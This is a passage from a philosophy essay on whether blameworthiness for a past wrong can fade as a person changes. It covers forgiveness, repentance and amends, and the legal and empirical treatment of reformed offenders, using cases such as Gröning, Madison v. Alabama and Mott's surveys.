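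Matheson objects that the terms in this argument all mean the same thing, so it merely states that blameworthiness never ends. He also thinks it overlooks the difference between becoming blameworthy and remaining blameworthy. In *Is Blameworthiness Terminable?* (2025), Clarke points out that Matheson quoted the argument without its first premise, about remaining guilty. To reject that premise, Matheson would have to accept that someone could truthfully say, "I was guilty of that offence, but now I am not guilty of it," and Clarke thinks nobody could.

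Clarke is right that this would be strange to say, but that may not help him much. Calling Marta guilty of the theft may only mean that she did it, that it was wrong and that she had no excuse. All of this will always be true, in the trivial sense that Khoury and Matheson accept. The argument works only if she is also blameworthy now, which they dispute. Clarke reports in *Still Guilty* that Andreas Carlsson made a similar distinction. Carlsson agreed that people remain guilty of wrongdoing forever, but thought the debate mattered because we want to know whether blame is appropriate at a particular time.

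Matt King argued for interminability in a 2014 blog post, and the resulting discussion inspired Khoury and Matheson's paper. As Matheson quotes him, King thought that someone who meets the sufficient conditions for being blameworthy today will continue to meet them indefinitely. Matheson replies that those conditions explain how someone becomes blameworthy, and that King assumed without argument that they are also enough for her to stay blameworthy. John Martin Fischer, who gave Khoury and Matheson their comparison of blameworthiness to diamonds, sided with King in a comment on the post.

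Clarke rejects the charge that interminability theorists confuse becoming blameworthy with remaining so. He says they recognise the distinction but hold that what makes someone blameworthy for an offence also keeps her blameworthy. He contrasts blame with admiration, which is commonly an assessment of a person overall or in a role such as orator, and so can stop being fitting when the person changes. Blame is a response to someone for a particular act. If only the act matters, nothing Marta does later can affect whether blame for it is fitting. This makes the interminability view coherent but gives its opponents little reason to accept it.

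In *Forever fitting feelings*, Howard (2022) approaches the question through a puzzle about emotions. Anger, grief and regret tend to fade, and this seems fitting, yet it is hard to see how it could be. According to Matheson, Howard's main point is that the facts that make such feelings fitting never change. If Marta inexcusably wronged the shop's owner, it will always be true that she did, so he will always have a reason to resent her. Matheson thinks this argument again assumes what it needs to prove, because the wrong might give the owner a reason to resent Marta only while she remains blameworthy.

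If Howard is right, we need to explain why it is usually reasonable for anger to fade. Clarke borrows a case from Jules Coleman and Alexander Sarch. When Megan is ten, her ball rolls harmlessly into the flowerbed of a neighbour, Mr Anderson, who shouts at her until she cries. He never apologises. It would be unreasonable for her to resent him as strongly thirty years later, but this doesn't suggest that he has become less blameworthy. Clarke compares her resentment to grief, which can reasonably weaken although the loss is as great as ever. One explanation, which he takes from Oded Na'aman, is that the time a person has already spent grieving changes how much grief the loss gives them reason to feel. So people may have reasonably stopped being angry with Marta because of how long they have been angry, even if she is as blameworthy as ever.

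### Blaming the dead

If blame represents someone as having a flaw in his present psychology, and death destroys his psychology, no dead person is blameworthy. Clarke finds this incredible, since people rightly blame Hitler without supposing that he now has bad attitudes. Khoury and Matheson had tried to avoid the problem by saying that it will always be true that Hitler in early 1945 is blameworthy, although he is not blameworthy today. Clarke replies that they have accepted only that we can judge that Hitler was blameworthy. We can judge that someone was blameworthy without blaming him, as we often do after forgiving him.

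Matheson has two answers. A terminability theorist could deny that death ends blameworthiness, since she can choose among many accounts of what makes it fade. Alternatively, we can blame Hitler as he was when he was alive, much as we might admire a dead friend's dancing. Clarke objects that when we blame Hitler, we blame the man himself, not a separate object called Hitler in the past, so the blame is unfitting if it misrepresents him.

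Matheson's second answer also reduces the disagreement between the two sides. He allows that we can fittingly blame a reformed wrongdoer as she was at the time of her offence. On his view, then, the shop's owner can fittingly resent Marta as she was at 22 for as long as he lives. He would be mistaken only if he resented her as she is at 50, and he may find it hard to tell which he is doing.

### Guilt after reform

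Matheson's main example is a woman who steals something early in life, as Marta did. She later reforms her character, makes amends and receives her victim's forgiveness. Howard argued that someone like her may still feel guilty. If her guilt is fitting, it is also fitting for her victim to resent her, because both feelings depend on her being blameworthy.

Matheson replies that her guilt shows, at most, that she is still blameworthy to some degree. Interminability requires that she be exactly as blameworthy as before, and he finds it hard to believe that nothing she has done since has reduced it even slightly. If she feels as guilty as ever, Matheson thinks memory can explain why. People usually relive what they feel guilty about, and in reliving it they easily mistake their past self for their present one. She may also keep the memory vivid because it reinforces her reform, which is an admirable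 reason for blaming herself more than she should.

This explanation assumes that she is less blameworthy than she was. An unreformed thief who feels guilty also relives her crime, and nobody would say that this makes her guilt a mistake. So Matheson shows that blameworthiness can end even if guilt lasts, but not that lasting guilt is unfitting.

### What blame could still fit

Nearly everyone agrees that people should stop blaming Matheson's reformed thief. Clarke sees "a meanness of spirit" in continuing to blame such a person as much as before. But he explains this through the ethics of blame, the reasons for and against blaming someone who is blameworthy. He thinks remorse and reform can give us reasons to stop blaming someone who is still blameworthy, just as you can have good reasons not to remind a friend of an old debt she still owes. Matheson regards this as the most powerful objection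 to terminability, the view that blameworthiness can end, because opponents of that view could explain every example he offers in the same way.

Matheson responds by asking what blaming the reformed thief would imply about her. In his view, blame stings because it represents the offender as still having a flaw, or as someone whose act still reflects what they are like. He doesn't see how it could hurt the reformed thief to hear that she did something wrong but has since put it right and redeemed herself. People say this to persuade someone to stop blaming herself. But an unreformed thief may well be stung to hear that stealing was typical of her. He concludes that blame must concern what people are like now.

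Clarke says that to blame someone is to hold an offence against her, so Matheson considers what this could mean in the thief's case. It would not be fitting to demand that she pay her moral debts, because she has paid them, or to be disappointed in her, since others can again place their hopes in her. Distrust would be inaccurate because she is trustworthy. If none of these milder attitudes fits, Matheson argues, indignation surely doesn't either. He takes this as a reason to think that blameworthiness for a minor wrong can cease altogether.

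Clarke calls this a forceful challenge and answers it with an example. The thief and her victim have made their peace, but you have never confronted her about the theft. You intend to tell her plainly what you think of it, and to tell others who have an interest in the matter but don't know about it. Until you are satisfied, you will not treat her as if the theft had never happened. Clarke thinks that you still hold it against her and that your attitude may be fitting. Whether blame fits can depend on the relationships between the people involved, so an attitude that no longer fits for the victim might still fit for you.

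If the thief still owes you an explanation, she has not met all her duties, and Matheson could say that this is why you can still blame her. Clarke replies that redemption doesn't require her to settle things with everyone who might blame her, and that she is blameworthy as long as there could be someone in a position to blame her fittingly. So Marta might be blameworthy at 50 even if everyone who knows her has rightly stopped blaming her. This weak requirement makes interminability easier to defend, but it also gives the people around Marta less reason to care whether it is true.

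### Blame as something to use up

Some terminability theorists think that blameworthiness ends when the offender has suffered enough, whether or not she has changed. Carlsson holds that to be blameworthy is to deserve to feel guilty, so blameworthiness shrinks as a person comes to deserve less guilt. Douglas Portmore's view has a similar result. Clarke objects that praiseworthiness doesn't fade in this way. Harriet Tubman is no less praiseworthy for freeing slaves after she has taken pride in it or been praised enough. He also thinks these views imply that the dead aren't blameworthy, since people who no longer exist can't deserve to feel anything.

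Fazeli (2026), in *The Boundaries of Blameworthiness*, tries to reconcile the idea that blameworthiness can end with the practice of blaming the dead. He argues that to be blameworthy is to deserve morally relevant harm, where harm includes any setback to a person's interests, even one she never feels. Her blameworthiness diminishes as she receives the harm she deserves and can end when she has received it all. If she dies first, Fazeli thinks she remains blameworthy because the dead still have interests that people can set back. Posthumous harm can then reduce her remaining blameworthiness.

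On this account, Marta's change of values would not by itself make her less blameworthy. If nobody found out about the theft and she never suffered for it, she would be as blameworthy at 50 as she was at 22. But if she had faced harsh consequences that she deserved at 23, she might have stopped being blameworthy while she still thought property was a fraud. This result is odd if blame is about what a person is like, and more natural if a wrongdoer incurs something like a debt. However, the debt view requires believing that the dead can continue to discharge what they owe.

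### Real lives and atrocities

Nobody lives for 530 years, and few people lose every distinctive feature of their younger selves. Khoury and Matheson admit that Leon's case is outlandish, but they cite a 2016 study of personality between the ages of 14 and 77 as a sign that many people change significantly. They also think their account explains why we are often ambivalent about old offenders. If the police find a former Nazi guard living quietly in Canada half a century after the war, we may not know what to feel about him, partly because we can't tell how much he has changed.

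Matheson notes that Phillips questioned in 2022 whether the account applies to real life. Phillips doubts that our ambivalence is mainly about the elderly guard's state of mind. A guard may have taken part out of ordinary cowardice or shallowness rather than fanaticism, so it is unclear which flaw to check for fifty years later. Phillips thinks that blame is part of a process of addressing a wrong, and that we are uneasy because so much time has passed without anyone addressing it. This seems closer to how people react to such cases. Even if doctors could prove that the guard's character had changed completely, people who feel uneasy about him would probably still feel that way if he had never answered for what he did.

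Many philosophers, including Fischer, think that someone who commits an atrocity can never stop being blameworthy, however much he changes or tries to repair the wrong. Matheson replies that this would not refute terminability, since its defenders need only one kind of wrong for which blameworthiness can diminish. He claims only that blameworthiness for minor wrongs can diminish and cease, and he leaves open whether the same is true of more serious wrongs.

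An exception for atrocities would still be awkward for the connectedness account. On any version of the function, a person with no relevant connections to the wrongdoer has no blameworthiness left, whether he stole £3,000 or killed a thousand people. Khoury and Matheson's leading example is Leon's massacre, so they are wrong about him if atrocities are an exception. Accounts on which blameworthiness ends through suffering or harm can explain the exception more easily, because a mass murderer might deserve more than anyone could undergo in a lifetime. Marta's theft is a much better case for terminability than Leon's massacre, because it was a minor wrong and most people would easily believe that she is less to blame for it at 50 than she was the morning after.

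## Repentance, amends and forgiveness after reform

Suppose Marta, at 50, finds the owner of the shop, tells him she took the £3,000 and says she is sorry. She can be sorry only because she has changed, since at 22 she thought he had no right to the money. But she can repent only of something she did herself. Nobody repents of a stranger's theft, however much they regret it. Repentance is puzzling because it requires her to accept the theft as her own act, yet the more she has changed, the less she seems to have in common with the person who committed it.

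### Owning an act that one rejects

Much of the puzzle comes from an ambiguity in the word "own". To own an act can mean to admit doing it or to stand behind it, and a penitent does the first but refuses to do the second. Khoury reports in *Forgiveness, Repentance, and Diachronic Blameworthiness* (2022) that the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy described repentance as a change of heart in which the wrongdoer withdraws his endorsement of what he did and joins his victim in condemning it. Marta is numerically the same person as the thief, so she can truthfully admit the theft, and her new values allow her to condemn it.

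This works less well for extreme cases. Leon, the conquistador who becomes a saint over five centuries, has no memory of the massacre. If someone proved that he was responsible, he could truthfully say "I did it", but he might feel only the horror he would feel when reading about any massacre. Repentance seems to require some grasp of how the act looked to the person doing it. Marta remembers thinking that shopkeepers had it coming, and that thought is part of what she is ashamed of.

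Matheson argues that a reforming wrongdoer must retain her earlier conception of herself to ensure she keeps making amends, and he suggests that this is why wrongdoers often have a duty to remember their wrongs. If he is right, someone who forgot her crime as her character improved would have neglected part of what she owed.

In *Transformation and Exoneration*, Ramsoomair (2019) accepts that a big enough change can undermine a criminal's responsibility for past crimes, but denies that this makes him rehabilitated. She thinks rehabilitation depends on how he changed, especially on whether he takes responsibility for the crimes by making them part of the story he tells about his life. So even if his change has broken his connection to the past, he can choose to restore it. This is probably the most that Leon could do. But people sometimes take responsibility for wrongs that were never theirs,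 as when a new headteacher apologises for what the school did to pupils decades ago. So if Leon took responsibility, that would not show that he was still responsible beforehand.

### Forgiving someone who has changed

If Marta repents, the owner may want to forgive her. According to an old paradox, he could never fittingly do so. Khoury assumes that full forgiveness requires a person to stop blaming, and sets the paradox out like this:

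1. One can appropriately forgive only a blameworthy person. If Marta had an excuse, there would be nothing to forgive.
2. The appropriate response to a blameworthy person is blame, not forgiveness. To stop blaming her would risk condoning what she did.
3. So one can appropriately forgive only people whom it is not appropriate to forgive.

Many philosophers reply that repentance makes forgiveness appropriate. Murphy thought that a wrongdoer sends his victim a demeaning message by his act and withdraws it by repenting. Leo Zaibert complained that this account gives repentance a "quasi-magical" power without explaining it. Others deny that repentance has this power. Brandon Warmke and Michael McKenna claim that Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, would still have been blameworthy if he had repented immediately. One reason, given by Oliver Hallich, is that a remorseful rapist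 is still numerically identical with the man who committed the rape.

Khoury thinks that these critics all assume that blameworthiness is forever, which he and Matheson had argued against. Without that assumption, the paradox depends on an ambiguity. The first premise is true of people who were blameworthy when they acted, while the second is true of people who are blameworthy now. Someone who was blameworthy then may be less so now, so the conclusion doesn't follow. This also lets Khoury answer Zaibert. Khoury holds that genuine repentance consists in getting rid of the flaws that the act expressed, so it reduces blameworthiness without any magic.

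Hallich had also argued that if repentance did make someone a numerically different person, there would be nobody left to forgive. But most change is partial. Suppose that Marta's theft deserved blame of 4 out of 10 and that her repentance has reduced this to 1. The owner has heard nothing from her for 28 years and still resents her at 4. When she apologises, he learns that she has changed, which he had no way of seeing before, and his resentment goes. Khoury regards a similar case, in which repentance has removed all the blameworthiness, as a paradigm of fitting forgiveness. He suggests that we notice forgiveness mainly because we know so little about how other people are changing. If the owner had watched Marta improve and resented her a little less each year, Khoury would say that the owner had still forgiven her, though not at any particular moment.

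This view implies that forgiveness is not always optional, because once the owner knows that Marta deserves only 1 out of 10, he is mistaken to keep resenting her at 4. It also implies that no act is unforgivable in principle, since even a murderer deserves no blame once the relevant connections are all gone. And the owner can forgive Marta without losing self-respect, because he can still blame her as she was at 22.

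Clarke objects that this leaves nothing to forgive. Remorse, apology and reform are good reasons for forgiving someone, but many terminability theorists think they also remove blameworthiness. If they have removed all of Marta's blameworthiness, an owner who stops blaming her is correcting a mistake rather than forgiving her, just as he would be if he discovered that someone else took the money.

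Matheson had suggested two ways to deal with this problem. One is to treat forgiveness as something like acknowledging that a person is no longer blameworthy, which Clarke thinks is a misunderstanding of forgiveness. The other is to hold that reform makes forgiveness appropriate, but the act of forgiving ends blameworthiness. Clarke replies that this would give the owner an extraordinary power, since by forgiving Marta he would make it unfitting for anyone to blame her. It is also unclear who would have this power if she had wronged several people. Perhaps only the last to forgive her would.

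Clarke is right about the second suggestion, but the first is better than he allows. If the owner discovers that a lodger took the money, he learns that he was wrong about Marta all along, whereas if he discovers that she reformed at 35, he learns that his resentment was accurate for thirteen years. Letting go of resentment that was once accurate is closer to forgiveness than clearing an innocent suspect is. Khoury's account leaves out the common belief that forgiveness is the victim's to give or withhold. He accepts that some forgiveness may be like this, but doesn't try to explain it. In Marta's case, the owner could have no choice about the drop from 4 to 1 and still be free to decide about the remaining point.

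That would make forgiveness redundant only after a complete reform, and perhaps not even then. Dana Nelkin, whom Khoury quotes, thinks that to forgive someone is partly to release her from a special obligation she incurred by doing wrong, and Clarke agrees that forgiveness can cancel obligations. So if Marta could owe the owner something without being to blame, he could still release her from that obligation by forgiving her.

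### Amends that outlast blame

Compensation is the clearest example of a debt of this kind. Khoury and Matheson point out that people can have a duty to compensate the victims of a wrong simply because they benefited from it. Anyone who has benefited from slavery, for example, may owe compensation to its victims or their descendants. If the £3,000 helped pay for Marta's own shop, she is still benefiting from the theft at 50, however much she regrets it. The same reasoning could apply to a daughter who inherited the shop.

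But benefit can't be the whole explanation. If Marta had dropped the money in a river on her way home, she would have gained nothing, and she would still seem to owe the owner £3,000. A simpler explanation is that she incurred a debt by taking his money, and her present character doesn't affect whether she has paid it. People who borrow money do nothing wrong, and they still owe it even if they later decide that borrowing was foolish. Matheson also describes a wrongdoer's reparative duties as moral debts. The thief in his main example compensates her victim as well as reforming her character, and she would not need to do both if reform cancelled the debt. So the owner could forgive Marta the £3,000, as a bank might forgive a loan, even if she no longer deserved any blame.

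Marta may also owe people an explanation. Suppose the owner sacked an assistant over the missing money. Marta may be the only person who can clear the assistant's name, so she ought to say what happened, whatever her character is now. Even an innocent person can owe an explanation, as in Khoury and Matheson's example of the vicious rumour.

Apology is more difficult, because people who apologise normally accept that they were at fault. Khoury and Matheson leave open whether Leon's expressions of regret would count as a genuine apology. If Marta is no longer blameworthy, she can't truthfully say that she is to blame, but she can say that she was, which is probably what the owner wants to hear. It would be odd if reform removed her duty to apologise, since at 22, before she reformed, she could only have pretended to be sorry.

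Apologizing also lets Marta tell the owner that she has changed, which he could not have known if she had improved in silence. Matheson cites Linda Radzik's view that a wrongdoer who has changed morally is trustworthy again, but gives others evidence of this only by communicating the change. He accepts that even then, some victims will understandably never trust her again.

So Marta could in principle be free of blame and still owe amends, though this should be rare among people who are able to make them. If Marta says at 50 that stealing is wrong but has never sent the £3,000, which she could easily afford, the owner has good reason to doubt that she respects other people's property as much as she claims.

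### Altering an outlook and replacing it

Ramsoomair (2021), in *Answering for the past*, asks when it makes sense to demand that a changed person answer for what she did. She starts from Angela Smith's view that we are responsible for whatever it makes sense to ask us to justify. It makes no sense to ask a man to justify his height, but it does make sense to ask why he forgot his partner's birthday, even though he didn't choose to forget, because he would probably have remembered if he had cared more. Ramsoomair turns this into a test of whether he would still act this way if his judgments about the matter changed. If he would, there is no point in asking him to justify it.

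Ramsoomair applies this over time by arguing that a proper answer has to draw on reasons the person holds now, because otherwise it only explains how something came about. She illustrates this with Alex, the violent teenager in Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange* (1962). At the end of the original British edition, Alex is getting bored with violence and envies a friend who has settled down with a wife. Ramsoomair calls this an alteration. Alex has acquired new concerns and rearranged his old ones, but he hasn't yet lost the outlook behind his crimes, so he is still answerable for them. She then imagines a replacement, in which brainwashing has wiped out all of Alex's values and put new ones in their place. If we asked the brainwashed Alex why he had attacked people, he could only tell us what used to move him, so he is no longer answerable for the attacks.

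Most people's outlooks change gradually. For these cases Ramsoomair borrows an idea from Delia Graff's work on vague words. Two scoops of coffee may differ by a few grains and still be the same for making coffee. Similarly, a person remains answerable as long as her present outlook is "saliently similar" to her old one, meaning similar enough in the respects that matter to the act. There is no fixed threshold, and we may need to judge similarity more carefully for a murder than for a forgotten birthday. The contrast between alteration and replacement therefore matters less than it first appears. Whether Alex remained answerable would depend on whether he kept his taste for violence, however much the rest of his character changed.

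Ramsoomair also argues that repudiating the past does not make someone less answerable for it. Drawing on Marya Schechtman, she claims that a convert who is deeply ashamed of her sins must still have access to the sinner's point of view, or she would feel no conflict. Her real-life example is Stanley "Tookie" Williams, a founder of the Crips street gang, whom California executed in December 2005 for murders he committed in 1979. In prison he renounced the gang and wrote children's books discouraging young people from joining it. But he refused to tell the authorities how the gang operated, because he regarded that as snitching. Ramsoomair concludes that he had altered his outlook without replacing it and was arguably still answerable for the murders, though she thinks this did not necessarily justify punishing him.

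Khoury thinks that penitents are less blameworthy because they have got rid of the attitudes behind their acts. If she is right that their shame shows those attitudes survive, that is a problem for his view. She is right about some penitents, such as a man who is ashamed of a temper he still struggles to control. But Marta can be ashamed of the theft without being at all tempted to steal. She only has to remember how it seemed to her at 22, which she can do without still seeing it that way.

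Ramsoomair's test also has a problem. If someone asks Marta at 50 why she took the money, she can say that she thought property was a fraud and that she was wrong. By Ramsoomair's standard this is an explanation and not an answer, because Marta no longer accepts the reasons she is giving. Yet it is what most victims would hope to hear, and they would be much less happy with a defence of the theft. A penitent accounts for her act without defending it, so the test seems to show whether someone could still defend what she did, not whether she has to account for it.

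### Whether the cause of the change matters

Suppose four women each stole £3,000 at 22 and all have the same respect for property at 50. Ann worked hard to become more honest. Beth drifted into her new views as she grew older and acquired things of her own. Cath suffered a brain injury that ended her hostility to the rich but left her able to reason about right and wrong. Doctors changed Dora's values without her consent.

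On the connectedness account, all four are equally blameworthy now if they were so at the start and have lost the same flaws to the same extent. Khoury says that repentance is only one way of breaking the relevant connections. A change presumably counts as repentance only if it comes about in a particular way, such as through the person wrestling with what was wrong with her character. So the other three may be no more to blame for their thefts than Ann is, even though only she has repented.

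Ramsoomair also judges mainly by the result of the change. She thinks a head injury could end Alex's answerability if it destroyed enough of his old outlook, but that he would still be answerable if the brainwashers gave him values much like his old ones. Khoury could disagree, because he holds that an earlier belief is connected to a later one only if it caused the later one. Similarity alone can't be enough, or two strangers with the same outlook would have to answer for each other's crimes. Ramsoomair at least has to add that the person answering is the one who did the act.

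Ramsoomair thinks the cause of a change matters mostly as evidence of whether it will last. In the novel, prison officials condition Alex to feel sick whenever he has a violent impulse. She imagines that the treatment continues and that he eventually comes to prefer a quiet life because he can no longer be violent. She compares him to a partygoer who stays in partly because he can't recover from hangovers as he once did. She trusts this change less than the one in the Alex who grows up, because growing up alters much more of his character, and those other changes help sustain his new outlook.

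Khoury also considers whether people could escape blame too easily. He thinks genuine repentance is normally slow and often painful, because a person's deepest values are so bound up with her other beliefs and feelings that she can't usually lose one without changing a great deal else. A minor wrong, however, may call for only a small change in character.

Clarke's example of the pill that changes a wrongdoer's values raises a similar problem for Ramsoomair. On her view, a criminal could stop being answerable for his crimes by paying someone to brainwash him. She can't reply that he is answerable because he chose the procedure, since she rejects the idea that a choice somewhere in a person's history is enough to make him answerable now, and this choice came from an outlook he no longer has. He would still owe his victims compensation, but many people will want to say he is also to blame.

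They may also feel that Ann deserves better treatment than Cath or Dora. This may be partly because Ann deserves credit for her efforts to change, which is compatible with all four being equally to blame for their thefts. Fazeli could add that, if painful remorse counts as a harm, Ann may have received some of the harm she deserved while reforming, whereas Beth simply grew out of her old opinions.

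### Changing for the worse

Suppose instead that Marta's contempt for shopkeepers has hardened, and that at 50 she boasts about the theft. Khoury suggests that she may have become more blameworthy for the theft, because the values behind it have grown stronger and she endorses them more fully than she did then. Marta can express her change by "doubling down", just as a penitent can express hers by apologising.

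Multiplying her original blameworthiness by the share of connections remaining can't give this result, since that share can never be more than 1. Khoury would need to compare the strength of the flaw now with its strength at the time of the act. If Marta's contempt had grown by half and blameworthiness rose in proportion, her blameworthiness for the theft would rise from 4 out of 10 to 6. But it is hard to believe that her boasting makes her more to blame for what she did 28 years ago. Boasting about robbing someone wrongs him again, and people who blame Marta more may just be adding blame for the new wrong. Clarke, who thinks that blameworthiness for an act never changes, should explain the added blame in the same way.

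On the connectedness account, a change for the worse can reduce a person's blameworthiness for a past wrong. A man who was too timid at 22 to warn his neighbours about a fire might be fearless and cruel by 50. He is then less to blame for his silence because he has lost the flaw that explained it, although he is a worse man than he was. These judgments are consistent, since people can still blame him for his cruelty. On this account, losing the old flaw reduces blameworthiness whether or not the person has reformed.

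If blame can fade, credit presumably can too. Khoury and Matheson believe that praiseworthiness is not forever, but they don't argue for it. Suppose a woman risked her life at 22 to hide a family of refugees, but at 50 she despises refugees and thinks she was a fool. If praising someone for an act implies that she still has the good qualities behind it, this woman no longer deserves praise for hiding the family. Clarke can agree that she is no longer admirable overall, but if praise, like blame, is a response to a particular act, she still deserves it for what she did. Either way, the family surely still has reason to be grateful to her, just as Marta's victim still has a claim to his £3,000.

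If Parfit's ninety-year-old laureate should no longer answer for an injury he caused at twenty, because so little connects him to the young man he was, then he should also no longer get credit for a rescue he carried out at that age. Many people will be readier to stop blaming someone for an old wrong than to stop crediting them for an old kindness, and the connectedness account doesn't explain why. Clarke's appeal to the ethics of blame explains this better, because we often have reasons to stop blaming someone but seldom have similar reasons to stop giving them credit.

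## How courts and ordinary people judge the changed offender

If Marta took the £3,000 from a shop in England, prosecutors could still charge her at 50, because English law sets no time limit for prosecuting theft. In the United States, federal prosecutors have five years to bring charges for most crimes, so their time to charge her with a comparable federal theft would have run out when she was 27. Her change of values makes no difference to either result. It could affect her sentence or release date, but the people who decide these also consider what she might do next, so their decisions aren't based only on what she deserves.

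### Limitation periods

In *Statutes of limitations and personal identity*, Mott lists six justifications that legal theorists have proposed for limitation periods. Three concern courts and police: old evidence is unreliable, a legal system needs some limit on the number of live cases, and a deadline encourages the police to investigate promptly. The fourth is a right to repose, meaning a right to stop worrying about punishment after enough time has passed. The fifth is that late punishment no longer deters anyone, and the sixth is that people reform over time, which makes it unnecessary and unfair to punish them. Only this last justification and Parfit's suggestion about weakened connections depend on how the offender has changed.

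According to Mott, theorists most often defend time limits on prosecution by appealing to evidence, prompt investigation and repose, but there are good replies to all three. Judges can already exclude unreliable evidence case by case, which a blanket time limit can't do. The police are under pressure to solve crimes quickly anyway. And saying that offenders have a right to repose doesn't explain why they have it.

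Limitation periods do not follow reform closely, which makes reform a weaker explanation for them. The clock runs for thieves who are still stealing as well as for those who stopped years ago. Mott notes that in almost every American state it pauses while the suspect is outside the state. So if a robber flees Massachusetts for New York, the police may be able to arrest him as soon as he returns, even if he has changed as much as he would have at home. Courts could hear evidence about whether each offender has reformed, as parole boards do, which weakens the case for using a fixed period as a rough substitute.

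Robinson, Seaman and Sarahne (2024), in *Rethinking the Balance of Interests in Non-Exculpatory Defenses*, distinguish defences that show the defendant wasn't to blame from defences that protect even someone who may be fully to blame, because exempting him serves another social interest. Limitation periods fit most naturally in the second group. If so, we can't infer anything about what Marta deserves from the fact that an American prosecutor could no longer charge her.

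Grandjean (2026), in *Time as a Moral Defense?*, argues that the passage of time is not a moral defence in its own right and matters only because it allows other things to happen, such as psychological reform, repentance and repair of the wrong. Suppose Marta had fallen into a coma on the night of the theft and woken at 50 with the same opinions, having not returned the stolen money. It is hard to see why the 28 years should count in her defence. Kitai-Sangero (2015), in *Between Due Process and Forgiveness*, agrees that time alone carries too little moral weight to bar a prosecution, but thinks that a change in the offender's personality, even one that alters how he sees his offence, isn't always a strong enough reason either.

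### What parole boards ask

A parole board must judge what an offender is like now, years after the crime. In England and Wales, the Parole Board can direct a prisoner's release only if it is satisfied that protecting the public no longer requires her confinement. Reform matters to this decision as evidence about risk, so a prisoner who had become too frail to hurt anyone might qualify for release without any change of heart.

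California's Supreme Court took a similar approach in 2008 in the case of Sandra Lawrence, who had murdered her lover's wife in 1971. The parole board wanted to release her, but the governor overruled it, largely because of how she had carried out the murder. The court ruled in her favour, deciding that an old crime, however serious, doesn't by itself show that someone is dangerous today. Boards in California also look for remorse and "insight", an understanding of what led to the crime. A prisoner who could say only that she used to be a different person would probably do badly at such a hearing, since she wouldn't have explained why she killed or why she wouldn't do it again.

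New York's parole law requires the board to consider the risk a prisoner poses and also whether releasing her would make light of her crime to the point of undermining respect for the law. The board can therefore accept that she is harmless and thoroughly reformed, and still keep her in prison. Parole doesn't cancel a prisoner's sentence, and the authorities can usually send her back if she breaks the conditions of her release.

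### An old atrocity and a forgotten murder

West Germany abolished its limitation period for murder in 1979, largely so that courts could go on trying Nazi killers. In 2015, a court in Lüneburg convicted Oskar Gröning, then 94, as an accessory to the murder of 300,000 people. As a young SS man at Auschwitz, he had counted the money the SS took from arriving prisoners. Decades later he spoke publicly about what he had seen there to refute Holocaust deniers, and at his trial he said he shared in the moral guilt. Eva Kor, a survivor of the camp, publicly forgave him, but other survivors who had joined the case said they could not. The court sentenced him to four years in prison, but he died in 2018 before beginning his sentence.

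To convict Gröning, the judges had to establish that he was the man who had worked at the camp, that he knew about the killing, and that his work helped the killers. They didn't need to know whether he still held any of his attitudes from seventy years earlier, although on the connectedness account his blameworthiness would depend on this. A defender of that account could say that trials also allow survivors to testify and establish in public what happened. That might justify trying a man who no longer deserved punishment, but the four-year sentence would be harder to justify.

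Vernon Madison's mind changed in a different way, through strokes that left him with vascular dementia while he was on death row. He had killed a police officer in Mobile, Alabama, in 1985, and his lawyers said that he could no longer remember the killing. In *Madison v. Alabama* (2019), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the Constitution does not forbid executing a prisoner merely because he has forgotten his crime, though he must be able to reach a rational understanding of why the state wants to execute him. Justice Elena Kagan pointed out that people can understand the Civil War without remembering it. But the Court added that dementia can destroy a prisoner's understanding just as psychotic delusions can, and it sent the case back to Alabama's courts. Madison died in prison in 2020.

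The justices thus rejected something close to Locke's view that we shouldn't punish people for crimes they have forgotten. Madison's execution did depend on his state of mind, but the test was whether he could understand why he was being punished, not how much of the killer's psychology had survived. Alabama could have executed him even if his character had completely reformed, as long as he had that understanding, but not if he had lost it while keeping all his memories and traits.

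Ordinary people seem to agree that forgetting is not an excuse. Gomez-Lavin and Prinz (2019) report in *Parole and the moral self* that participants in their pilot work didn't treat it as one.

### Whether people think punishment lapses

Mott wanted to know whether limitation periods persist partly because people find them intuitive. He ran five studies on Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. In one, 275 people read about John, who usually waits until he is sober before driving home from a bar. One night he drives drunk, weaves across the road and gets home without hitting anything. The police later find security footage that identifies him with certainty. Some participants read that the police found it the next day, and others that they found it after three years, six years or a longer interval, up to thirty years.

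Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that it was right to arrest and punish John. Agreement fell as the delay grew, with a correlation of −0.32, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. The trend is clear, but the delay explains only about a tenth of the variation in people's answers. Worries about old evidence can't explain the trend, because the footage left no doubt about what John had done.

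Mott also asked how connected John now was to the man who had driven drunk, whether he had a right to stop worrying about arrest, and whether the prospect of punishment after such a delay would have deterred him. Connectedness fell with time almost exactly as support for punishment did. Once Mott took these answers into account, the delay no longer had a significant effect on support for punishment. This suggests that people thought the delay mattered because it weakened John's connection to his past and strengthened his right to stop worrying about arrest.

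Answers about repose predicted views on punishment much more strongly than answers about connectedness did. But the questions about repose and punishment are very similar. Anyone who thinks the police shouldn't arrest John will probably say he has a right to stop worrying about arrest, so their answer about repose may just reflect their opinion about punishment.

In another study, 277 people read that a friend found out about the drunk driving and told John he should be ashamed of himself. They too thought the criticism less appropriate the longer ago the offense had happened (a correlation of −0.27). Rules of evidence and court backlogs don't apply to a friend's criticism, so something else must explain the decline. Connectedness and beliefs about deterrence each explained part of it, but the delay still had an effect after Mott controlled for both. If people were responding to time alone,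 they disagree with Grandjean, but they may have assumed that John had driven sober ever since, which is the kind of change Grandjean thinks matters.

A correlation between two sets of ratings doesn't show that one caused the other. Participants gave their view on punishment first, and some may have rated John as less connected because they had just let him off. So Mott ran further studies in which he varied how much John had changed and kept the elapsed time the same. In these studies, John was a first-year student who shoplifted an MP3 player. He was either a punk with a mohawk and a band or a jock (a sporty, sociable student), and by graduation he had either stayed the same or become the other type. Someone discovered the theft four years after it happened.

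Participants thought criticism and punishment were less appropriate if John had changed. The effects were modest. Judging from the statistics Mott reports, the change in John explains roughly 7 per cent of the variation in views about criticism (245 people) and 3 or 4 per cent of the variation in views about punishment (242 people, and 249 in a repeat of the study).

Any effect is surprising here, because giving up punk concerts for football has little to do with shoplifting. Mott admits he had thought it implausible that a change of social circle would affect opinions about punishment. Khoury and Matheson say that only relevant connections count towards blameworthiness, but these participants seem to have also counted irrelevant ones. So the studies support Parfit's idea as a description of how people think, but they also give us a reason to distrust some of the participants' judgments.

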